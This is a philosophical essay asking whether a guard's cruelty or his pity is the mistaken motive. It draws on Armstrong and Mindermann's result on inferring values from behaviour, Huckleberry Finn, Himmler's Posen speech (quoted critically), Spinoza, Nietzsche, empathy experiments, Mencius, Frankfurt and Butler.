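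### One pattern of blows, three sets of values

Watching the guard's behaviour alone cannot show which of his motives is mistaken either. An observer could call a motive mistaken if it leads him away from what he really values, but would first need to know what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They were studying AI systems that infer what people want from what they do, but the result applies to any observer.

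The argument uses three terms. A policy (π) specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function (R) gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. A planner (p) is whatever turns the person's values into actions, including his biases, lapses and bad habits. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

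Suppose a guard strikes a prisoner hard when a hood covers the prisoner's face and holds back when the guard can see it. In the table below, holding back always has a value of 0, and the numbers for striking are invented.

| What he values | Striking, face visible | Striking, face hidden | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 1 | Well when the face is hidden, badly when he sees it |
| Sparing people | −1 | −1 | Well when he sees the face, badly when it is hidden |
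| Both | −1 | 1 | Always well |

The three guards would behave identically, but for different reasons. In the first row, the guard wants to hurt prisoners, but seeing their faces distracts him. In the second, he wants to spare them, but he forgets that there is a person under the hood and goes along with the other guards. In the third, he values harm but cares more about sparing someone whose face he can see, and he makes no mistakes.

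Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This holds because one can always describe a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy whatever the person values.

More observation does not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose the guard is allowed to choose whether the prisoner wears a hood, and he asks for one. He seems to want to hurt people and to know that seeing their faces puts him off. But an observer could also count the request as another lapse by a man who wants to spare them. That second reading is probably strained, but we judge it so because of what we already believe about how people go wrong, which we did not learn from this guard's behaviour. Similarly, the guard who secretly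 gives up a week's pay to stop the beatings probably cares about the prisoner, but that conclusion assumes he is not giving up the money by mistake.

Someone who wanted to help the guard act on his values would give him a hood if he valued harm, and take it away if he valued sparing people. If the helper is wrong about which he values, all of the help makes things worse by the guard's own standards.

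### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both.

Some absurd explanations of the guard's behaviour are among the simplest. One is that he values nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he values exactly what he does at each moment, and always chooses it. A third is that he hates everything he does and always picks the worst option. Each is hardly longer than a description of his behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to reproduce the behaviour.

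A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe how people go wrong. For example, one experiment found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but do not prove it. All their claims about simplicity also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is one character long.

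Their result about opposite values matters more for the guard. If a planner and a reward function together explain someone's behaviour, reversing both gives the same behaviour. The reversed explanation needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about equally simple. In the first two rows of the table, for example, a man who values harm and chooses badly when he sees a face is the exact reverse of a man who values sparing people and chooses badly when he doesn't see one.

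The third row can't help us find out which of the guard's motives is mistaken, because it assumes that nobody ever makes mistakes. It is simpler, since it doesn't need to include distraction or forgetting, but preferring it for that reason would also commit us to saying that every smoker who fails to quit wanted to go on smoking.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison needs care because the reward function represents what the guard values, and he could value something terrible. Even an observer who had found the right row would know only which blows were mistakes by the guard's own standards. The result shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to find the right row, but one may still exist.

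### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People often judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough to tell values from mistakes. But the assumptions are not the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds when they heard an argument.

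A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes at random but make a mistake less often the more value it loses them. In the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing one option over another equal the exponential of the difference in their value. If the guard strikes nine times out of ten when the prisoner is hooded, the odds are 9 to 1, so striking is worth about 2.2 units more to him than holding back (the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2). If he strikes only one time in ten when he sees the prisoner's face, striking is worth about 2.2 units less to him than holding back.

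These numbers describe the man in the third row, with a little noise. But the calculation ruled out the other two rows only by assuming that the guard makes no systematic mistakes, such as being distracted by faces.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. It considers a person who is still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible in the long run, the observer can learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate the person's values, within limits that depend on how often each situation comes up.

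*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists approach the problem. It describes research on professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred from this what they believe about their chances. It also suggests that experiments could help by showing how behaviour changes in new surroundings. That is good advice if the observer already knows roughly how people turn values into choices. Otherwise, the guard's behaviour in the new surroundings will still fit several rows.

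*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people err from cases in which the observer already knows what they want. It mentions earlier work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they don't want to hit obstacles. That assumption is safe for drivers, but an observer who studied the guard this way would have to assume that he doesn't want to hit prisoners, and whether he wants to is what the observer is trying to find out.

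### Distress as a sign of error

The guard's distress goes on inside him, so it may be better evidence of his motives than another action would be. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside a person could help, and give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be trusting the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win. We could tell which if we could see whether she was calculating from her cards or from his confidence, but to see that we would have to know what the processes in her head stood for.

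Reports of feelings have the same limitation. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who could join a group, stay out or postpone the decision. Two possible versions of this person send the same messages and report the same feelings, but differ in a preference about commitment that neither has expressed. Any method that relies only on those records must be wrong at least half the time about one of them, and more records of the same kind do not help. One could still learn what people want by asking a new question.

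An observer can use the guard's nausea only by assuming something about what it means, and it fits two opposite assumptions. One is that when an act distresses the person who does it, the act was a mistake by his own standards. The guard's sickness after beating a hooded man then points to the second row, in which he wants to spare people and forgets them. The officers who told sick policemen that they were weak assumed the opposite. They took the sickness to be the fault, something that interfered with the men's task, as faces do for the guard in the first row.

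The first assumption is more humane, but it gives strange results in other cases. It implies that the nurse who shakes after cleaning a child's burns made a mistake by cleaning them. It also implies that if Doyle lies awake, ashamed that he was too soft to strike the prisoner, he made a mistake by sparing him.

A defender could limit the assumption to distress that comes from pity over unjustified harm. The assumption would then no longer count against the nurse, and Doyle's shame would no longer count against his mercy. But the defender would be treating pity as more reliable than shame, and would need to know which harms are justified before deciding whose distress is evidence of a mistaken motive.

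## Whether the empathic motive could be the mistaken one

Doyle, who judges that he ought to strike a prisoner but pities him too much to do it, has a famous fictional counterpart in Huck, the white boy from Missouri in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near a free state, Huck starts to feel guilty. He believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm, and that by keeping quiet he is helping to rob her. He decides to turn Jim in, and at once feels happy and light.

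When Huck paddles off to turn Jim in, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways then ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft despising himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any feeling for another person, such as pity for someone's loneliness, and he insists that such a feeling is not a judgement about what one ought to do. All the reasons Huck thinks of favour turning Jim in, but he finds that he can't do it.

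Most readers are glad that he can't. If every case were like Huck's, step 4 of the argument from distress would seem right, since the person should always keep the sympathy and drop whatever opposes it. Bennett's other examples make that step harder to accept.

### Himmler's speech and a frightened child

On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler spoke to senior SS officers at Posen about the extermination of the Jews. He said that most of the officers knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses side by side, or five hundred, or a thousand (*From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, 1943). He told them that enduring this and staying decent, except for cases of human weakness, had made them hard.

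Bennett takes Himmler to be praising men who kept their sympathies and killed anyway. He thinks Himmler was such a man himself, and that this gave him nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind. On this reading, Himmler's conflict has the same form as Huck's and as a third conflict Bennett describes, in which a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor.

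| | Thinks it right to | Feels sympathy for | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huck | Turn Jim in | Jim | Sympathy wins |
| Himmler, as Bennett reads him | Exterminate the Jews | The victims | Principle wins |
| The mother | Let the doctor examine her child | The child | She may do either |

All three would regard giving in to sympathy as weakness, but the mother would be right, because she ought to hand the child over however much his screams upset her. So anyone who says that Himmler should have listened to his sympathy needs a reason that does not also apply to her. Someone who wanted to reverse step 4 could say that the guard is in her position, and that his pity for the prisoner is another feeling that a responsible person has to overcome.

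Bennett has no neutral test for telling the cases apart. When he calls a morality bad, he means only that he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he admits that he can't prove his own morality is better. He adds that nobody, including Himmler, can coherently call the morality they now accept bad, just as nobody can coherently say that they believe something but it is false.

Bennett instead advises people to expose their principles to pressure from their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have let his horror make him a pacifist. Principles also help people to behave well when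 they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. This advice is sensible, but to follow it the guard would already have to know whether he is more like Owen or the Allied soldier.

### Doubts about the two examples

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Bennett has completely misread Himmler. Elsewhere in the speech (*Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, 1943), Himmler told the officers to be honest, decent, loyal and comradely only to people of their own blood, and called it a crime to worry about other peoples. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for anyone he persecuted. Himmler was already discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone, and he blamed them on the strain of constant self-discipline.

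The speech supports Holton in another way. Soon after praising his men for staying decent, Himmler said that they had no right to take even a fur, a watch or a cigarette from the dead, and that the few who had stolen would die for it. His idea of decency seems to have included not stealing. So what upset him at Minsk need not have been pity.

Still, Himmler expected the killing to trouble some of his men. Bennett quotes him describing a narrow path between becoming heartless ruffians and becoming soft and having nervous breakdowns. The comparison with Huck holds if even one SS man pitied a victim, saw his pity as softness, and fired, and there were probably many who did.

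Scholars also disagree about Huck. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour that began in 1895, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience". Holton found that Twain had added a line to his reading copy in which Huck, paddling away from the raft, can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If so, Huck has no settled judgement to act against when he lies to the men. Holton thinks that Huck's feeling for Jim already seems moral to Huck himself, and Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck is responding to Jim as a person without realizing it. Alan Goldman, according to the PhilArchive abstract of his *Huckleberry Finn and moral motivation* (2010), denies that Huck is irrational when his explicit judgement about right and wrong fails to move him. That would help Doyle, who counts as irrational under the narrow-scope rule for being merciful.

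These disputes concern how to describe a boy whose sympathy led him to do the right thing. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, asks how far anyone could rely on that sympathy. Near the end of the novel, a family is holding Jim in a cabin from which Huck could easily free him. Huck instead goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants the escape to resemble an adventure story. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is delighted by how well it works. They also fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders.

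Holton sets these chapters aside because Twain seems to stop portraying Huck's mind carefully in them, and many literary scholars read them as an allegory of race relations after the Civil War. But Clarke also has evidence from the chapter Bennett uses. When Jim says he will get someone to steal his children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck feels for their owner, a man he has never met, and feels nothing for the children. A slave-owning society has shaped whom Huck sympathizes with, so his sympathy can hardly be an independent check on what that society taught him.

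### Spinoza on pity

Spinoza objected to pity even in its best form. In the translation in Project Gutenberg's *Ethics*, proposition 50 of Part IV holds that pity is "in itself bad and useless" in someone who lives by reason. The proof is short:

1. Pity is a kind of pain, and pain is bad in itself.
2. The good effect of pity is that we try to free the other person from misery.
3. Reason alone can lead us to do this, and only when we act from reason do we know for certain that what we do is good.
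4. So a person who lives by reason gets nothing from pity except the pain.

Spinoza adds that people who are easily moved by tears often do things they later regret, partly because tears can be false.

The nurse who cleans a child's burns is a good example for Spinoza. If she could do it without shaking, she would be happier and the child would be no worse off. The guard is a less obvious example, but Spinoza would say the guard doesn't need nausea, because reason would tell him not to beat the prisoner.

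This argument counts against pity, but it does not support the harmful motive. Five propositions earlier, Spinoza argues that hatred can never be good, because we try to destroy the people we hate, and he draws the same conclusion about anger and revenge. He also says that a person who lives by reason tries to repay hatred with kindness. So if the guard followed Spinoza's advice completely, he would lose both his pity for the prisoner and his wish to hurt him, but would still help him.

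Spinoza knew that few people live by reason, and he calls a person inhuman if neither reason nor compassion moves them to help others. He thinks a man who repents is doubly wretched, because an evil desire overcomes him first and then pain does, but that repentance still does more good than harm because people seldom live by reason. He compares shame to pain in an injured limb, which is good because it shows that the flesh has not died. A guard who beats prisoners is plainly not living by reason, so on Spinoza's account he is better off keeping his pity until he can act from reason instead.

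The proof depends mostly on its third step. A pain that is bad in itself can still be useful, as a toothache is when it gets someone to see a dentist. Pity is useless only if reason could motivate the same actions without it, and many philosophers since Hume have doubted that reason can move anyone to act without some feeling or desire.

### Nietzsche on guilt

Friedrich Nietzsche attacked guilt, which he called bad conscience. In the *Second Essay* of his *Genealogy of Morals* (1887; translation from Standard Ebooks), he imagines early humans as half-animals, suited to war and wandering, who were suddenly confined in an organized society. They still had their aggressive instincts, but punishment kept them from acting on these against other people. Nietzsche thinks instincts that find no outlet turn inwards, so these people began to persecute themselves. He thinks the pleasure selfless people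 take in denying themselves is also a form of cruelty.

Suppose Nietzsche is right, and the guard lies awake after the beating, calling himself a brute. His guilt is then the same desire to be cruel, directed at himself, so it doesn't oppose his cruelty to others. Step 2 of the argument would be wrong to treat these as two motives. Nietzsche calls bad conscience an illness, and the guard could regard his sleepless nights as a symptom of it.

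Nietzsche also doubts that many wrongdoers feel real remorse. He claims that through most of history, people who were caught and punished thought that something had unexpectedly gone wrong, as one might about a disease or a rockfall, rather than that they should not have done what they did. A guard who regretted the beating only in this way would be more careful next time.

The prehistory is speculation, and Nietzsche himself presents it as a hypothesis. It is also hard to state exactly. Risse (2001) notes that Nietzsche's remarks on bad conscience are difficult to combine into one coherent account, and that another scholar, Ridley, gave up on several as confused.

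Even if guilt began as cruelty, that would not settle what it is worth now. Nietzsche argues in the same essay that the procedures of punishment are older than the purposes people later found for them, so a punishment's origin doesn't reveal its purpose. The same should be true of guilt. He also sees some good in the illness, comparing it to pregnancy and suggesting that it may have first brought beauty into the world.

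His account also fits distress about oneself much better than distress about the victim. It fits a guard who lies awake calling himself a brute, but it fits less well a guard who lies awake wondering whether the prisoner's ribs are broken and gets up to fetch a doctor. In Batson's experiment, feeling for the victim made students readier to volunteer for electric shocks when they could have left. A taste for suffering would not explain that effect, even if volunteering for shocks looks a little like self-punishment, as Nietzsche's followers might point out.

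### One child or eight

More recently, the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have drawn on experiments to argue that empathy is a poor moral guide because, as Clarke summarizes their argument, prejudice and parochial outlooks shape it. We feel more for one identifiable person than for many anonymous ones, and more for people in our own group than for strangers. If Bloom and Prinz are right, the guard may pity this prisoner only because the prisoner is in front of him.

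In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people how much they would give to save either one sick child or eight, when the total cost of treatment was the same. Some participants saw the children's pictures and were told their names and ages, while others learned nothing about them. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of Americans, who imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give away any part of it. The average offers are below, and can be compared only within a column because the two experiments used different scales.

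| | Kogut and Ritov, 2005 | Repetition, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One child, identified | 53.0 | $2.75 |
| One child, unidentified | 36.1 | $2.85 |
| Eight children, identified | 30.0 | $2.72 |
| Eight children, unidentified | 45.4 | $2.70 |

In the first experiment, one child identified by name and face attracted far more money than eight such children, although the same sum would have saved all eight. But each group had only about 28 people, and their answers varied enormously. When the experiment was repeated with about 230 people in each group, the single identified child's advantage disappeared.

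The replication was weakened by its use of the original photographs, which were distorted and which Kogut and Ritov had advised against using. But other evidence also suggests that the effect is tiny or absent. Majumder and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of 22 experiments that found an average correlation of only .05 between identifying a victim and receiving help. When other researchers reanalysed those experiments and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to .002.

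So one of the best-known charges against empathy is probably false, or at least greatly exaggerated. The charge that it ignores numbers has more support. In the replication, people offered no more to save eight children than to save one, although some other experiments have found that people give more when more victims need help. Each person saw only one version, so nobody knowingly treated eight lives as worth no more than one.

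Majumder and colleagues also found evidence for the charge of favouritism. They told some participants that the identified children were American and others that they were Russian. For a single child, the average offers were $2.94 if the child was American and $2.58 if Russian, a difference that could be due to chance. For eight children, they were $2.80 and $2.22, a difference less likely to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that people do favour their own group, though the size of the gap may not apply to other pairs of countries because Americans may have particular feelings about Russia.

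Empathy can feed a harmful motive. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025) showed 110 people, mostly students, short scenes in which one person hurt another, and asked how sorry they felt for each person and how harshly they would punish the aggressor. Those who felt sorrier for the victim tended to want harsher punishment, mainly because they thought worse of the aggressor. These are correlations, so they do not show that pity made anyone harsher. But a guard who has read a prisoner's file could feel so sorry for the woman the prisoner attacked that he hits the prisoner harder. Telling that guard to trust his empathy would not obviously help the prisoner.

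### Sharing pain and caring about it

One reply is that these are faults of sharing other people's feelings, which is different from caring about those people. Bloom himself objects to feeling what others feel but recommends a cooler compassion guided by reason.

Some experiments support him. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several in which identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. In one, people who read a personal letter from parents to their child with cancer felt more than people who read a description of the hospital's work, but were willing to give less. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones when the experimenters had put them in a bad mood, but not when they had put them in a good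 one. People in a bad mood may give partly to feel better, in which case the bias comes from personal distress.

This reply covers only part of the problem, because concern seems to be partial too. According to *Compassion Fade*, Kogut and Ritov's participants reported more compassion for a single identified child, as well as more distress. Camara and colleagues asked people how sorry they felt for the victim, which sounds more like concern than like shared pain. And whatever the Americans who offered less to Russian children felt, they were less willing to help them.

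A better reply accepts that people's concern is limited but denies that this makes it mistaken about those it does reach. Huck ought to care about Jim's children and feels nothing for them, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong to care about Jim.

Partial concern does harm when it only moves the suffering to someone else. Suppose the guard pities the prisoner in the first cell, whose face he knows, and so beats a stranger in the second cell instead. A king did much the same thing in one of the oldest discussions of this problem.

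### King Xuan's ox

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, talked with King Xuan of Qi about an ox the king had spared. A man was leading the ox past the king to kill it and consecrate a bell with its blood. The king could not bear its frightened look, which reminded him of an innocent person going to execution, so he told the man to use a sheep instead.

The king's subjects thought he was being stingy, but Mencius believed he had acted from pity, and explained that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. Mencius took this pity as proof that the king could become a good ruler. He was not one at the time, since he was eager for conquest and many of his people could barely feed their families. Mencius asked how the king's kindness could reach an animal but not his people, and compared him to a man who claims he can lift a huge weight but not a feather. Mencius argued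 that the king was able to care for his people but wasn't doing it, and that he should extend to them the feeling he had for the ox.

An attractive answer to Bloom and Prinz is that people who feel for one victim but not for others in the same position can correct the bias by widening their concern. Huck, for example, could have extended his concern from Jim to Jim's children, and then to everyone else who was enslaved.

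But the king could also have become consistent in the other direction. He might reason that if he can ignore thousands of hungry subjects, he can surely ignore an ox. He would then let the man kill it, and nobody could accuse him of treating like cases differently.

People may respond in this second way. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, taught donors that people tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. The donors then gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so the lesson reduced giving overall. This result is shaky because the one attempt to repeat the research listed in FORRT's replication record, *Sympathy and callousness*, failed when people did not favour identified victims in the first place.

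Other experiments show people moving in Mencius's direction. *Victim identifiability* also reports tests of unit asking, in which fundraisers ask people what they would give to help one child before asking what they would give to help a group. People who had answered the first question offered more for the group. They did not report stronger emotions, so they seem to have extended their help further than their feelings.

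Some people have hardened themselves on principle. Bennett's essay discusses Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who held that God justly torments sinners forever. Edwards wrote that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer and will not pity them, because they will know that God doesn't. If Edwards felt as little conflict about this as he seems to have, his sympathies and principles fitted together far better than Huck's, yet Bennett thinks Edwards's morality was worse than Himmler's.

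Himmler made an argument from consistency at Posen. He complained that every Party member favoured exterminating the Jews, but that 80 million Germans each wanted "his one decent Jew" spared. These Germans were in King Xuan's position, since each felt for the person he knew and accepted the deaths of the rest. They could have become consistent either by extending their concern to all the others, as Mencius would have told them to, or by making no exceptions, as Himmler wanted.

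So consistency cannot show that pity should win, nor can it show that cruelty should, because cruel people are selective too. Himmler wanted to starve and enslave foreigners, but he also wanted his men to be comradely, and he said that each of them had shuddered at having to shoot fellow Nazis in the purge of 1934. He imagined an officer refusing to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work would kill them. He wanted the officer to feel for German mothers instead of the women digging, so he answered that without the ditch German soldiers, the sons of those mothers, would die.

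The guard is probably selective in the same way. He wants to hurt the prisoner, but he would be horrified if someone hurt his son. If unevenness is a reason to distrust his pity, it is also a reason to distrust his cruelty. He could remove the unevenness in his cruelty by wanting to hurt everyone or no one.

The guard would probably reply that the cases differ because the prisoner has done something to deserve the beating and his own son has not. That is a fair kind of answer, and King Xuan could likewise have said that people matter more than oxen, or that he needed the bell. But the guard's answer depends on what the prisoner did and on whether anyone deserves a beating for it, and he could be wrong about both. Himmler gave this kind of answer at Posen when he told the officers that they had a duty to destroy the Jews, who he falsely claimed wanted to destroy them.

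## Settling the conflict by what the agent endorses or judges best

If consistency cannot be used to settle whether the guard's cruelty or his pity is mistaken, perhaps we can settle it by asking which motive he endorses. A person endorses one of their motives when they side with it, for example by wanting it to govern what they do. The guard may think of his cruelty as something that comes over him and that he would gladly be rid of, or he may think of his pity that way. On this proposal, the mistaken motive is the one he does not endorse.

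The proposal doesn't rely on an outside moral standard, so a cruel man could not complain that someone had imposed one on him. It also considers what the guard thinks of his own motives, which his nausea and behaviour don't reveal.

### Desires about desires

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in a 1971 article distinguished first-order desires, to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A student may want both to go out and to work, and she may want the desire to work to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt calls this last kind of desire a second-order volition.

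A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts two addicts from the article. Both want to take a drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire not to take it, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. If both take the drug, only the unwilling addict has acted on a desire she wanted not to act on.

The guard's desires to hurt the prisoner and to spare him are both first-order. If he were a wanton, he would have no view about which desire should move him, so the proposal would give us no way to tell which was mistaken.

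A second-order desire is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent the guard's own position when his other desires don't. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives a fuller account based on identification. He treats the feelings and desires that people find in themselves as raw material. A person can accept a desire as his own, perhaps only with weary resignation, and usually does so without noticing. The desire then has some place, however low, among his preferences. He can also reject a desire, giving it no place among them even if he still feels it strongly.

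Frankfurt imagines that he has a sudden, unexplained urge to kill his son, whom he loves. The urge horrifies him. Firing his pistol would satisfy it, but he denies that this gives him even a weak reason to fire. If the urge overpowered him, it would control him without legitimate authority.

This affects the earlier example, in which a hard blow, a light blow and no blow each had one score for the guard's cruelty and another for his pity. Adding the scores led him to strike lightly, but assumed that both motives counted. If he disowned his cruelty, he would ignore its scores and prefer not to strike. If he disowned his pity, he would prefer to strike hard.

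Frankfurt calls a person ambivalent if he identifies with two desires that are bound to conflict. Ventham and Coninx explain in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention* that wanting both pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet doesn't count, because with more money one could have both. A person is wholehearted if the desires he identifies with do not conflict. He can be wholehearted and still feel torn, as the unwilling addict does, because he only has to be clear about which desire he identifies with. Neither desire has to disappear or weaken.

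### Three guards

Suppose three guards, Cole, Pike and Lund, each want a prisoner to suffer for its own sake and also pity him. Their motives are equally strong, and all three vomit after the same beating.

Cole is ashamed of enjoying the prisoner's pain and wishes he didn't. Pike is ashamed of his pity, which he calls squeamishness, and hopes it will wear off. Lund stands by both motives. He wants to go on hating the prisoner, but he would think less of himself if he stopped feeling sorry for him.

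| | Sides with | Disowns | Motive to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole | Pity | Cruelty | Cruelty |
| Pike | Cruelty | Pity | Pity |
| Lund | Both | Neither | No answer |

Step 4 of the argument from distress, that the guard should give up the harmful motive, is therefore right about Cole but wrong about Pike. Pike resembles the SS men whom Himmler praised for overcoming their weakness, and by this standard he is correct to treat his pity as foreign to him. The standard gives Lund no guidance. He may still choose, perhaps by settling on a light blow, but his choice would not show that either motive was a mistake.

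We could instead ask what each guard judges best, rather than what he sides with. The answers are usually the same, but they can differ for someone like Doyle, who judges that he ought to strike a prisoner and can't bring himself to do it. Frankfurt calls an action unthinkable for a person who finds that he cannot go through with it, even if he thinks it appropriate or required. An addict wants to stop and can't, whereas a man who can't hit someone helpless may be glad that he can't. If Doyle is glad, he sides with his pity against his own judgement, but if he despises himself for holding back, as Huck did, he probably doesn't.

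The guards could also be wrong about themselves. Frankfurt thinks it is hard for people to know what they really care about, or what they will be able to do when the time comes. Pike's nausea might be the first sign that he cares about the prisoner more than he admits, but Cole's enjoyment could equally be a sign that he is crueller than he likes to think. Neither guard could find out just by noticing which feeling was stronger.

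### Strength and authority

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman who published his sermons in 1726, argued that a motive's strength is different from its right to govern. In *Sermon II. Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, he imagines an opponent who says that people, like animals, follow their nature whenever they act on their strongest impulse. On this view, the ambitious and the dissolute would be following their nature as much as the virtuous, and nobody could blame them.

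According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler's Moral Philosophy*, Butler thinks people use "nature" to mean one of three things: any motive that humans have, the motives that are strongest in them, or the principle that has authority over the rest. Butler's opponent uses the second meaning, but Butler thinks only the third can guide anyone.

Butler's argument begins with an animal that follows bait into a trap and dies, acting according to its nature. A man who foresees the same ruin and rushes into it for a moment's pleasure has also followed his strongest desire, but Butler thinks he has acted against his nature. The man went against his sensible concern for himself, but going against one motive isn't enough to make an act unnatural. If he had held back, he would have gone against his appetite, and nobody would call that unnatural. He also didn't go against his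 strongest motive, since he followed it. So concern for oneself must be superior to appetite in some way that has nothing to do with strength.

Butler then argues that conscience is superior to the passions in the same way. By conscience he means the capacity to reflect on one's own motives and actions and approve or disapprove of them. A passion can overpower conscience, but that doesn't give it authority over conscience. Butler writes that conscience would govern the world "had it strength, as it has right". He adds that if only strength mattered, a man who cruelly murdered his father would be acting as much in keeping with human nature as a dutiful son, and we would have to approve of both equally.

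The distinction explains why intense distress can't show which of the guard's motives he should follow. In *Sermon III. Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, Butler discusses an ancient saying that torture and death are less contrary to human nature than injustice. On his reading, people may dread torture far more than injustice, even though injustice is more contrary to their nature. In the same way, a guard might vomit at the sight of blood and feel only slightly uneasy about beating an innocent man, yet the unease might still be the feeling he ought to act on.

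Pity also doesn't have authority just because it is natural. Butler thinks people are naturally disposed to kindness and compassion, but he also thinks the passions that lead them astray are natural. He says that kindness, considered only as natural, can no more be a law to us than those passions can. The guard would have to ask which motive his conscience approves. Cole's conscience approves of his pity, but Pike's seems to approve of his cruelty.

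Butler could reply that Pike has not really consulted his conscience. Even Butler's imagined opponent grants that everyone would approve of a humane action over a cruel one if their interests and passions were not involved. If so, all three guards would side with pity once they calmed down, and the standard would settle all three cases the same way. But Pike may be calm when he says that prisoners deserve to suffer, and he may have nothing to gain from it. If Butler insisted that some hidden passion must be misleading Pike, he would be assuming his conclusion.

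### A conscience that other people have trained

Suppose Pike grew up hearing from his parents, his teachers and later his officers that prisoners are vermin. He now surveys his motives, as Butler recommends, and condemns his pity. It's hard to see why that judgement should govern him if other people taught it to him.

Butler was confident that almost any honest person who asks whether an action is right will answer correctly. He considered two possible exceptions, partiality to oneself and superstition. He dismissed partiality as a kind of dishonesty, since the person excuses in himself what he would call unjust in someone else, but he admitted that superstition "may, perhaps, be somewhat of an exception". Pike's trouble is more like superstition than partiality, because he would approve just as much if another guard gave the beating.

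Butler also warned against taking the effects of particular customs for the standard of human nature. This is good advice, but Pike can't follow it by looking inwards, because what he learned as a boy feels like his conscience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler (1692—1752)*, Butler seems to have had in mind the moral standards that civilized people share. An observer could compare Pike's judgement with those, but would then be using shared standards to correct Pike's conscience. Someone would have to explain why those standards were any better, since Huck's neighbours shared their standards too.

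According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated the general difficulty as a dilemma. If the rules of conscience are reasonable in themselves, people should follow them for that reason, and the fact that they come from conscience adds nothing. Otherwise, conscience is an arbitrary authority that nobody has to obey. Pike's training makes the second possibility easy to see, but the dilemma also applies to someone whose conscience developed without indoctrination.

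Frankfurt takes a different approach, on which Pike's upbringing doesn't matter. He thinks people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes themselves. What counts is how a person now tries to define and manage himself. This view has some merit, because Cole may have learned to despise cruelty from his grandmother long before he could judge her reasons. If training by others disqualified a judgement, it would disqualify his as well as Pike's.

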